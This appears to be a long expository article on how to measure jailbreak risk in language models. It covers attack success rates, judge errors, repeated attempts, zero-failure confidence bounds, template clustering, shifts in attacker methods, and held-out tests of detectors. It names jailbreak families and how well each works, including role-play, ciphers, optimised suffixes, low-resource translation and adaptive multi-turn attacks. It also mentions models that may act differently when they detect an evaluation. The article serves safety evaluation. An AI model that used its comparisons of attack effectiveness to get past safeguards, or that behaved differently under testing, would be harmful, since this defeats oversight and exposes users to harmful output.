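# Do jailbreak risk estimates hold when attackers change their methods?

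## What a jailbreak risk estimate measures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce an answer it would normally refuse. Companies train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud, and the models usually refuse when someone asks directly. To get around this training, an attacker might present the same request as a story, write it in code, or append a string of odd characters that a computer search has found to weaken refusals. Many companies also add a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens prompts or the model's answers.

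These defences sometimes fail, and developers try to estimate how often. They usually apply known jailbreaks to a list of harmful requests, send the resulting prompts to the model and count how often it gives a harmful answer. That fraction is the attack success rate. A judge, which can be a person but is nearly always another model, decides which answers count as harmful. Whether a 2% rate on such a test means that about 2% of attacks will succeed in public use depends on what the test measured.

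An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share one technique. *TERM* (2026), a paper about a jailbreak defence, covers seven families, including amoral personas for the model to play, optimised suffixes (the odd characters above), ciphers, translation into other languages and scenarios nested inside scenarios. Some families work much better than others. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, written for the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven attacks on eight models with downloadable weights, using 264 harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% when the testers asked plainly to 18.65% under attack. Role-play and template attacks averaged 35.7% and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format averaged 32.8%, while encodings, blunt override commands and small changes to the text ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%.

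### The judge and the number of attempts

The choice of judge alone can move a success rate from one end of the scale to the other. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took 596 answers that people had already labelled and gave them to four automated judges. A classifier built for the purpose found 97% of the harmful answers. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, found 65%, 17% and 6%. People had called roughly 45% of the answers harmful; Gao's figures imply that the classifier would have reported about 53% and the weakest chat model about 3%. (The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a better-prompted judge would probably do less badly.)

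Cruder judges can instead overcount successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight attacks on three small models using two methods. The first was keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second used a model to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing the answer was. One attack, which translates requests into languages with little training data, succeeded on 96.0% of requests by the first method and 2.7% by the second. In 31 of the 50 answers they inspected from one of the models, the model had only translated the request back into English.

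Rankings of models by jailbreak risk may be more reliable than the absolute rates. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a keyword judge with a model judge across 79 models. The two judges rank the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.87) but give different rates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring for a developer choosing between two models, but it doesn't help one who needs the failure rate itself.

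Judges may also make more mistakes when the attacks change. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under several attacks, and the judges they tested did only slightly better than chance on average. The dedicated classifier that did well in Gao's test was only 45% accurate on its worst pairing of attack and model. Selection probably explains part of the gap, since the labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged, and these are likely to include many confusing cases. Still, the errors were large enough that, on one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

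Success rates also differ in what they are a fraction of. Some papers divide successes by attempts, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) divides by conversations, and many papers divide by requests, counting a request as a success if any attempt on it works. Under the last convention, the rate depends on how many times the attacker tries. If each try has an independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − q)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. No request yielded a success under the stricter judge when the model answered each one once, but half did when it answered each one 100 times. The formula only holds if the tries really differ. As *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out, repeating a prompt doesn't help the attacker if the model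 always gives the same answer to it.

The number of attempts can also change which attack is most successful. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization and another that uses a model trained to write suffixes. The random changes succeeded less often than the suffixes on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, they succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes. Across three attackers and two judges, the attack success rate against GPT-4.1-mini at 1,000 attempts ranged from 72.2% to almost 100%. A failure probability therefore applies only to a specific combination of model, attack distribution, judge and number of attempts. It may also depend on whether the model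 has guardrails, since Maple and colleagues expect a system with guardrails to resist attacks better than the model alone.

### Comparing two success rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain when it makes sense to compare two jailbreak success rates. They treat a success rate the way a medical researcher treats the survival rate in a trial, as an estimate of some quantity in a wider population. To define that quantity, a tester has to state what counts as success, what distribution of harmful goals the test represents, and the conditions (access, resources, information) under which the attacker works. Together these make up a threat model. A comparison is sound if the two underlying quantities are worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and if the observed rates validly measure those quantities.

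Published comparisons of jailbreak methods measure different things for each method more often than one might expect. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that varying a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an optimised-suffix attack. But they in effect counted a request as a success for the first method if any of 392 answers was harmful, while they judged the second on a single answer per request. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance of a harmful answer per try gives a 98% chance of at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

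Validity can fail through the requests. In one study they reviewed, only one of ten supposedly harmful political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy. It can also fail through the judge, and here there is a simple formula. If α is the true share of harmful answers, then on average

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

In one example, two systems each fail half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The 60% rate results if the judge catches 90% of that system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones.

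The same formula gives an inconsistent result for the MLCommons benchmark. In a check against human labels, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. With those error rates, even a perfectly safe model would have an unsafe rate of about 37.9%, yet the overall rate under attack was 18.65%. So the judge must have made errors at quite different rates on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones, perhaps because the labelled set held more hard cases. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They also warn against inferring progress from a comparison with an earlier release, in which attacks raised the unsafe rate by 19.8 points rather than 7.57, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between releases.

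### Risk as a weighted sum

Suppose now that the model, the judge and the number of attempts stay fixed, and only the attacks vary. Overall risk is then an average over families, weighted by how common each one is:

p = sum over all families k of (share of family k) × (failure rate on family k).

Suppose a system fails on 2% of attempts from known jailbreak families, and then a new family makes up a tenth of all attempts and succeeds 40% of the time. The overall failure rate becomes 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. Nearly 70% of the failures now come from a family that was absent from the original test, so rerunning that test would still give 2%. At this success rate, the new family would double the overall risk even if it made up only one attempt in nineteen.

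Both the shares and the failure rates are hard to measure. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on a red-teaming challenge, a contest in which people try to break a model, where impersonation and fictional scenarios made up 51.0% of the adversarial dialogues. Success per dialogue ranged from 9.4% for encoding tricks to 17.2% for a family of attacks labelled data poisoning. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from bug bounties, expert red-teamers and academic papers, and 19 of them are ciphers. Each mix reflects how the attacks were collected, so a developer who averages over one of these collections weights the estimate by its proportions, regardless of which methods real attackers use.

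The failure rate on a family is itself an average. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 variants of an attack that teaches the model an invented letter code, on the small model Mistral-7B. The best variant succeeded on 81% of requests and the average variant on about 16%. For each of the 100 requests, at least one variant succeeded. The weighted sum describes a stream of separate attempts, so it understates the risk from someone who wants one particular answer and tries variants until something works. That person's chance of success is much closer to 100% than to 16%.

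### Three ways the attacks can change

Developers compute a risk estimate, or the threshold for an alarm, from a calibration set of attacks whose outcomes they already know. To apply the estimate to future attacks, they usually assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and future attacks together would not change their joint distribution, so nothing systematic separates them apart from their dates. If that holds, a rate of 2% in the calibration set predicts a rate of about 2% next month, within sampling error. But attackers have little reason to keep using last month's methods. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted values in their own forecasts describe one chosen set of requests under one attacker, model and judge, and may change if the distribution of requests does.

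In the mildest change, attackers use known families in new proportions. For example, role-play might fall from half of all attempts to a tenth, with ciphers taking its place. Only the shares in the formula change, so a developer who can observe the new shares can recompute the average from the old failure rates. The average cannot exceed the highest rate for any one family, so with the contest figures above, no mix of the seven families can raise the success rate beyond 17.2%. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the chance of failure for any given input stays the same. The remedy is to weight each old case by its likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of that kind of input in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the calibration set. Weighted conformal prediction, which attaches error guarantees to predictions, builds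 on this idea.

Family labels may be too coarse to capture some changes in method, though. If attackers keep using the letter code but all switch to its best variant, the family's share stays the same while its failure rate rises from 16% to 81%.

Risk is harder to estimate when the attacks include a family never seen before, because the formula then has a term with no data. Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new traffic must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set, and an attack that nobody had yet invented had no such chance. In the worked example, a developer who knew that a tenth of attempts came from a new family, but not how well it worked, could conclude only that overall risk was between 1.8% and 11.8%. To narrow the range, they would have to test the new family or argue that it is similar enough to the old ones to use their failure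 rates.

Risk is even harder to estimate for an adaptive attacker, who chooses or optimises the attack after learning something about the defence, because the distribution of attacks then depends on the defence being assessed. Such an attacker drops what fails and concentrates on what works, so the mix of attacks shifts towards the defence's weakest point, and the search may find variants that no calibration set contained. The average success rate of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to the success of an attacker looking for the most effective one. Collecting fresh data helps for a while, but if the developer patches the system in response, the attacker can start again from the patched version. Benchmark scores mostly leave out this kind of adaptation. The MLCommons test, for example, sends a fixed set of single prompts and excludes attackers who adapt over several turns.

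## Estimating failure probability from a fixed set of attacks

Suppose a developer chooses a model, a judge and a collection of attacks, then draws n prompts at random from the collection. If the judge labels k of the model's answers harmful, the estimated failure rate is k/n. A different draw would probably have given a slightly different count, so the developer should also compute an upper bound that the true rate is unlikely to exceed.

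### Bounding the rate

A common choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If a test finds k failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. Someone who uses this procedure on many tests will get a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

If there were no failures, the calculation is very short. The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives

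upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to the sizes of existing benchmarks. No failures in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. No failures in 2,100 prompts gives 0.14%. Prompt injection is a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. According to a recent news report, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, it succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in none of 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent draws, the same formula gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3%, or about one success in 44.

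The textbook confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, doesn't work when there are no failures, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

When there are some failures, the estimated rate depends on whether the developer counted prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The two-sided 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer. That rate is what matters to users, because they receive answers one at a time.

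The bound also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers, then finding no flagged answers bounds s × p at 0.57%, so the bound on p is 0.57% divided by s. Of the chat models that Gao tried as judges, the best caught 65% of harmful answers and the worst caught 6%. No flagged answers in 520 would give a bound of about 0.9% with the best judge and 9.6% with the worst.

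A small failure rate can still produce many harmful answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a rate of 0.57%, a million attacks would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. At a rate of one in 100,000, they would produce ten, which may still be far too many if the answers help with, for example, a biological weapon.

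### Prompts that share a template

All of these bounds require independent trials, but jailbreak prompts are rarely independent. Benchmark builders often write a small number of templates and fill each one with many requests. A template that gets one request past the model's refusals will often get others past them too, so the tenth prompt from a template adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

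design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, effective sample size = n / design effect.

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a template agree, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Suppose the 520 prompts came from 52 templates, with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.1. Then the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. Using 274 in the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

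This substitution is only a rough guide, as Kaur notes, because the design effect is an approximation for variances and doesn't give the exact probability of a clean result. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives a similar caution about thresholds and shows that the effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. In one experiment, the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for estimating a 95th percentile. A beta-binomial model works better for the jailbreak example. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and puts the bound at about 0.82%. If ρ were 1, the test would amount to 52 trials, and the bound would be 5.6%.

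We need data to estimate ρ for jailbreak templates, and the values measured on other benchmarks vary a lot. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, found an average ρ of 0.896 across 30 models, which reduced its effective sample to about 130 questions, a fortieth of the nominal number. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a ρ of about 0.74 for maths problems generated from templates, but about 0.03 for programming tasks grouped by software project.

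Qiu also checked the formula's predictions against real scores. When 100 maths problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Standard 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The design effect predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.77, but on held-out questions it grew by 3.52. Most of the gap arose because each 100-template draw included much of a small pool of templates, which made the scores unusually stable. A formula that allowed for this predicted a factor of 3.49.

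ρ can't be estimated from a clean test alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for clusters, but these are calculated from how far each outcome lies from the average, so they are zero when every outcome is zero. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that an interval that shrinks to a point because all clusters agree isn't evidence of zero uncertainty. Qiu's study estimated ρ from separate data. Using that estimate to widen the standard intervals brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98%, whereas resampling the ten templates reached only 85%. A developer with a clean result would similarly need to estimate ρ from an earlier test in which some of the attacks had worked.

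The same reasoning applies to attack methods. The MLCommons benchmark sends thousands of prompts to each model, but they come from only eleven attack methods. If these were a random sample of all attack methods and none had ever worked, the 95% upper bound on the share of methods that work would be about 24%, no matter how many prompts testers had tried with each. In practice, testers don't choose attack methods at random, so even this figure is optimistic.

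### How much a clean result can prove

Kaur's main question is how far a test result should change someone's mind. Consider two hypotheses, one on which the failure rate is p and one on which it is half that. The odds between them after the test equal the odds before it times a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. For no failures in n prompts the factor is

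((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, this factor is about 0.07, so someone who gave the higher rate a 50% probability should lower it to about 7%. With p = 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%. A clean result is weak evidence against a rare failure because a model with that failure would probably still have passed.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which any single result can move these odds under a fixed testing budget. The strongest possible evidence of safety is no failures in the largest test the budget allows, so one can calculate the ceiling before running any tests. The table shows how many independent prompts, all without a failure, Kaur calculates are needed to meet each of four standards of evidence.

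| Standard of evidence | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to meet every standard at a rate of one in 100 but only the weakest at one in 1,000. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, then for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm falls below this rate, because the true rates for the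 most dangerous categories are largely unmeasured.

These figures depend on the choice of hypotheses, because rates that are close together are harder to tell apart. If the acceptable rate were a hundredth of the elevated one, a tenfold shift at one in 100 would take 232 prompts rather than 458. That is about half as many, but the shortfall is a factor of a hundred. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

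Kaur also argues that, for common failures, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, this is true above a rate of about 0.13%. But I think the comparison is less striking than it sounds. Above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 is also evidence for the lower rate, because we would expect more failures at the higher rate. At p = 1%, for example, we would expect 5.2 failures at the higher rate and 2.6 at the lower, so a clean result and a single failure both favor the lower rate. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

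### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

The prompts so far have been fixed in advance, but human red-teamers usually try something, read the answer and adjust. Kaur counts a hundred probes sent this way by one expert as a single trial, because each probe depends on earlier answers. A second trial would have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. *Cortex* uses the same rule for automated attacks that make several passes.

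The upper bound depends heavily on whether each probe or each campaign counts as a trial. Suppose five experts each send 100 probes and none succeeds. If the 500 probes are treated as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a probe succeeds is 0.6%. If each expert's campaign is treated as one trial, the bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 45%.

Still, a few campaigns can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts if they succeed much more often against unsafe models than safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts with no failures would at a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign would instead break an acceptable model 85% of the time,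 one failed campaign would cut those odds by only a third.

To use this, a developer has to know both percentages. Measuring the first requires a positive control, a model known to be unsafe, to show what the red team can find. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Both percentages may also be wrong for the model under test, especially if it behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

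### From the tested attacks to other attacks

Every bound above assumes that attacks are drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Kaur argues that finding no failures on one distribution of attacks does not limit the failure rate on another, unless a further assumption links the two.

Suppose a model fails on every prompt in some group A and on no others. Its failure rate on the test distribution is then A's share of that distribution, and its failure rate in use is A's share of real attacks. If A makes up one in 10,000 prompts in the test distribution, a test of 520 prompts will miss A entirely about 95% of the time. Yet A could make up 99% of real attacks, and the model would then fail on 99% of them.

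The zero-failure bound correctly implies that Q(A) is probably below 0.57%, but it doesn't limit P(A), so the test can't rule out this example. Sampling more prompts from Q would eventually find A if Q(A) is above zero, but not if Q(A) is exactly zero, as it is for a newly invented method.

However, the argument shows only that a bad combination of model and attacks is possible, not that one is likely. A fairly modest assumption restores a bound. Suppose no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common among real attacks as in the test, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 10. Each kind of failure can then contribute at most ten times as much to the overall rate, so a test bound of 0.57% becomes a deployment bound of 5.7%. The example with group A violates this assumption because its ratio is 9,900. The dispute about a clean result should therefore be about whether such a limit is believable.

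*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about a related quantity, the chance that the next input produces a type of failure not yet seen. Without assumptions about the distribution, the only upper bound available before seeing any data is 1, even if testing and deployment draw from the same distribution. The paper's method uses the test data to tighten this bound, and it also works when the deployment distribution differs from the test distribution in a known way.

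There is little direct evidence on how far Q is from P for jailbreaks. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But most ordinary users are not attackers, so even a benchmark that matched real attacks perfectly could differ from their queries this much. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would show how far Q is from P.

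The limited evidence suggests that the choice of attack can greatly change the measured failure rate. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that one defended model failed on 3% of requests under one attack, with an upper confidence limit of 8.5%, and on 67% under another. Tests that leave out whole families of attacks show more systematically how often this happens.

### From one attempt to many

A developer may also want to extrapolate the success rate from a few attempts per request to many, with the attack held fixed. The formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − q)^N, would give the rate after N attempts if every request had the same chance q of success on each attempt. In practice some requests are much easier to get answered than others, which slows the growth of the success rate. Easy requests succeed early and further attempts on them add nothing, so the rest of the growth has to come from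 hard ones.

Feng and colleagues model the variation with a beta distribution in an estimator they call SABER. They make n attempts on each request and record the number of successes. Next they find the beta distribution, with parameters a and b, that makes these counts most likely. A request with success chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N, and averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of requests with at least one success:

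ASR(N) = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that most statistical software can compute. For large N the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). A small a means that many requests have chances near zero, so the last of them fall slowly. The version that did best in most of their tests takes the measured success rate at n attempts as its starting point and uses only a to project forward.

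The test of SABER used 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for twelve combinations of attacker, model and judge. From only 100 of those attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate q into 1 − (1 − q)^N, where N is the number of attempts, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. Such a request might have a true success rate of 0.5% per attempt, which would make success almost certain within 1,000 attempts. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases, it predicted that succeeding on 95% of requests would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts per request, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

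This is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, but the prediction was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, by as much as 6 points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which makes a model look safer than it is. The beta distribution also passed their test of fit in only nine of the twelve combinations. The others had borderline results or too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%.

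Requests that never succeed pose the biggest problem for such forecasts. Under any beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so the predicted rate always climbs towards 100%. Consider two models that each fail on 5% of single attempts. For the first, the chances follow Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%. The formula simplifies to 1 − 19/(19 + N), so at 100 attempts the attacker succeeds on 84% of requests. For the second, half the requests never succeed and the rest follow Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. At 100 attempts the rate is half of 1 − 9/109, or 46%, and it can never exceed 50%. (If every request had exactly a 5% chance, the rate would be 99.4%.)

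A small test would not reliably distinguish the two models. At ten attempts, the attack success rates are 34% and 26%, and with 100 requests a gap of this size is less than two standard errors.

Something similar shows up in real data. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections got through that model's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The first two figures are very close to the Beta(1, 19) example, which gives 5% and 34%, but the third is 21 points lower. One simple pattern that fits all three is that about 37% of cases never succeed and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance. Three points can't establish that this is what happened, but a forecast from the first ten attempts could easily have been far too high. (Opus 5 does much better, with a success rate of 2.0% after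 15 attempts on a Gray Swan prompt-injection test, as The Decoder reports.)

Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of unbreakable requests to the model, so that the curve levels off below 100%. That share is hard to estimate. If a request fails 100 times out of 100, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success per attempt is about 3%, and at 3% it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Testers therefore can't distinguish an impossible request from a difficult one without making many more attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, where many requests never succeeded in 100 tries, a beta model with an added share of unbreakable requests underestimated even the measured success rates at 100 attempts.

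*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a beta-binomial model for the same purpose, in place of a popular method that fits a straight line to success rates on logarithmic scales. The points on that line come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and they differ in precision. A small test may also stop before the straight part of the curve begins. The paper recommends giving extra attempts to the hardest requests, since success at large N depends almost entirely on how many requests have a near-zero chance of success on each attempt.

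Nguyen and colleagues point out that judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. Forecasts extrapolated from these labels will include the judge's errors as well as the model's failures.

All of these forecasts also assume that a given request has the same chance of success on every attempt. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks for this reason. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and data from independent attempts don't measure that improvement.

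## Tests on attack methods left out of training

To approximate a test on future jailbreak methods, researchers can treat a known method as if it were new. In a leave-one-family-out test, they set aside every attack from one family, such as ciphers, and use the other families to train a detector or compute an estimate. Then they check how accurate the detector or estimate is for cipher attacks. They repeat the process for each family, retraining or recomputing each time, and get one score per family.

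Standard evaluations instead use a random split, in which researchers shuffle all the attacks together, train the detector on perhaps 80% of them and test it on the rest. If the collection has 300 ciphers, about 240 go into training and 60 into the test. The test ciphers may contain new requests, but the detector has already trained on 240 examples of the technique. A good score therefore predicts performance on future attacks only if attackers keep using the same methods, which is the exchangeability assumption again. Leaving out a family drops that assumption for one family at a time. The ten scores are more informative separately than averaged, because a detector that catches 99% of attacks in nine families and none in the tenth still averages 89%.

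### What might carry over

Some studies of this kind test how well a detector distinguishes attacks from ordinary prompts. Others test how well a success predictor identifies which attacks will get a harmful answer from a particular model. A risk estimate depends on how often the model fails, which can change a lot even when a detector's accuracy stays the same.

In *SoK*, a survey and test of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that two attacks can both get past a guardrail every time and still have very different success rates. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, let through all 315 harmful requests written in Bengali, but Llama-3-8B, the model it was guarding, gave a fully harmful answer to only 4.4% of them. Prompt Guard also let through every attack from X-Teaming, a method in which AI agents plan a conversation and adjust it as they go, and 91% of requests succeeded.

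The same data allow a rough leave-one-out test of the failure rate itself. Without a guardrail, the nine attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B had success rates from 2% to 91%, with an average of 23.7%. These rates are shares of prompts or, for attacks that search or converse, shares of requests. If we predict each attack's rate from the average of the other eight, the predictions are off by 23 percentage points on average, about as much as the average rate itself. X-Teaming causes much of this error, but without it the predictions are still off by 12 points on average, compared with an average rate of 15%.

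A guardrail can lower the average attack success rate and still make the worst prediction for a left-out attack less accurate. GuardReasoner, which reasons about each prompt before deciding whether to block it, had the lowest average attack success rate of the guardrails tested. A developer who tested it on every attack except X-Teaming would have estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, but X-Teaming succeeded on 92% of requests.

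### Predicting which attacks succeed

In November 2024, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues first posted *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, an early test of ways to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts (although 35 × 300 is 10,500). An automated judge labelled the answers of five small models with downloadable weights. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether an attack would work. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Half the attacks in the data had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

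When the training and test sets both covered every method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the left-out method was typically under 70%, few probes got above 80%, and many did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better on a Mistral model that had no explicit safety training.

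A probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%. A lower score suggests that patterns associated with success in the nine known methods were associated with failure in the tenth. Reversing the probe's predictions could fix this, but nobody would know to do so until they had tested the new method, and by then they would need the probe less.

The researchers conclude that different methods tend to work through different features of the prompt, but acknowledge that there may be shared features their probes couldn't find. They trained each probe in the held-out test on only nine methods. Training on the other 34 might have worked better, since a wider range of attacks gives a classifier more chance to learn what they have in common.

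Success rates varied a lot between attack methods here too. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded on 4% of requests and the best on 40%. On the Mistral model, the figures were 26% and over 90%. A new method as good as the best one tested would therefore succeed several times as often as the median one.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Detectors have done better than this on average, but they still lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets into a set of 105,000 prompts. About 47% were malicious, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections, and the rest were benign. Fomin trained a linear probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to tell the two apart and evaluated it by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen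 benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into groups and tests on each group in turn. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models in the main comparison, the fall ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

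The reason to leave out a dataset rather than an attack type is that datasets differ in much more than the attacks they contain. One may consist of office emails and another of tool calls written in code. Six of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier could often get the right answer just by recognising the dataset. The datasets were easy to recognise, since a second classifier, trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time.

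Leaving out an attack type doesn't remove these clues if other prompts from the same dataset stay in training. Fomin gives the example of TaskTracker, an earlier detector whose developers tested it on new attack types from the same datasets as the training prompts. A detector can score well on such a test partly because the formatting matches its training data. The score would then be weak evidence of how well it handles the same attack types from other sources.

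Leaving out a dataset has the opposite weakness, since the technique may not be new. Many collections contain role-play attacks, so a detector tested on one collection's role-play may have trained on plenty from others. For a similar reason, Fomin merged two datasets that both came from attempts to extract a password under identical instructions. Fomin also warns that the test understates the problem when datasets share a methodology. A new jailbreak in public use would probably differ from the training data in both technique and source. To imitate that, a tester would have to remove an attack family from every training dataset, then test on examples of it from a source not used in training.

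The fall in accuracy also varied widely between datasets, so the average is little help in predicting individual results. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 97.9% with a familiar source to 96.7% with an unfamiliar one. On another, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. When each benchmark was left out of training in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a similar benchmark. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

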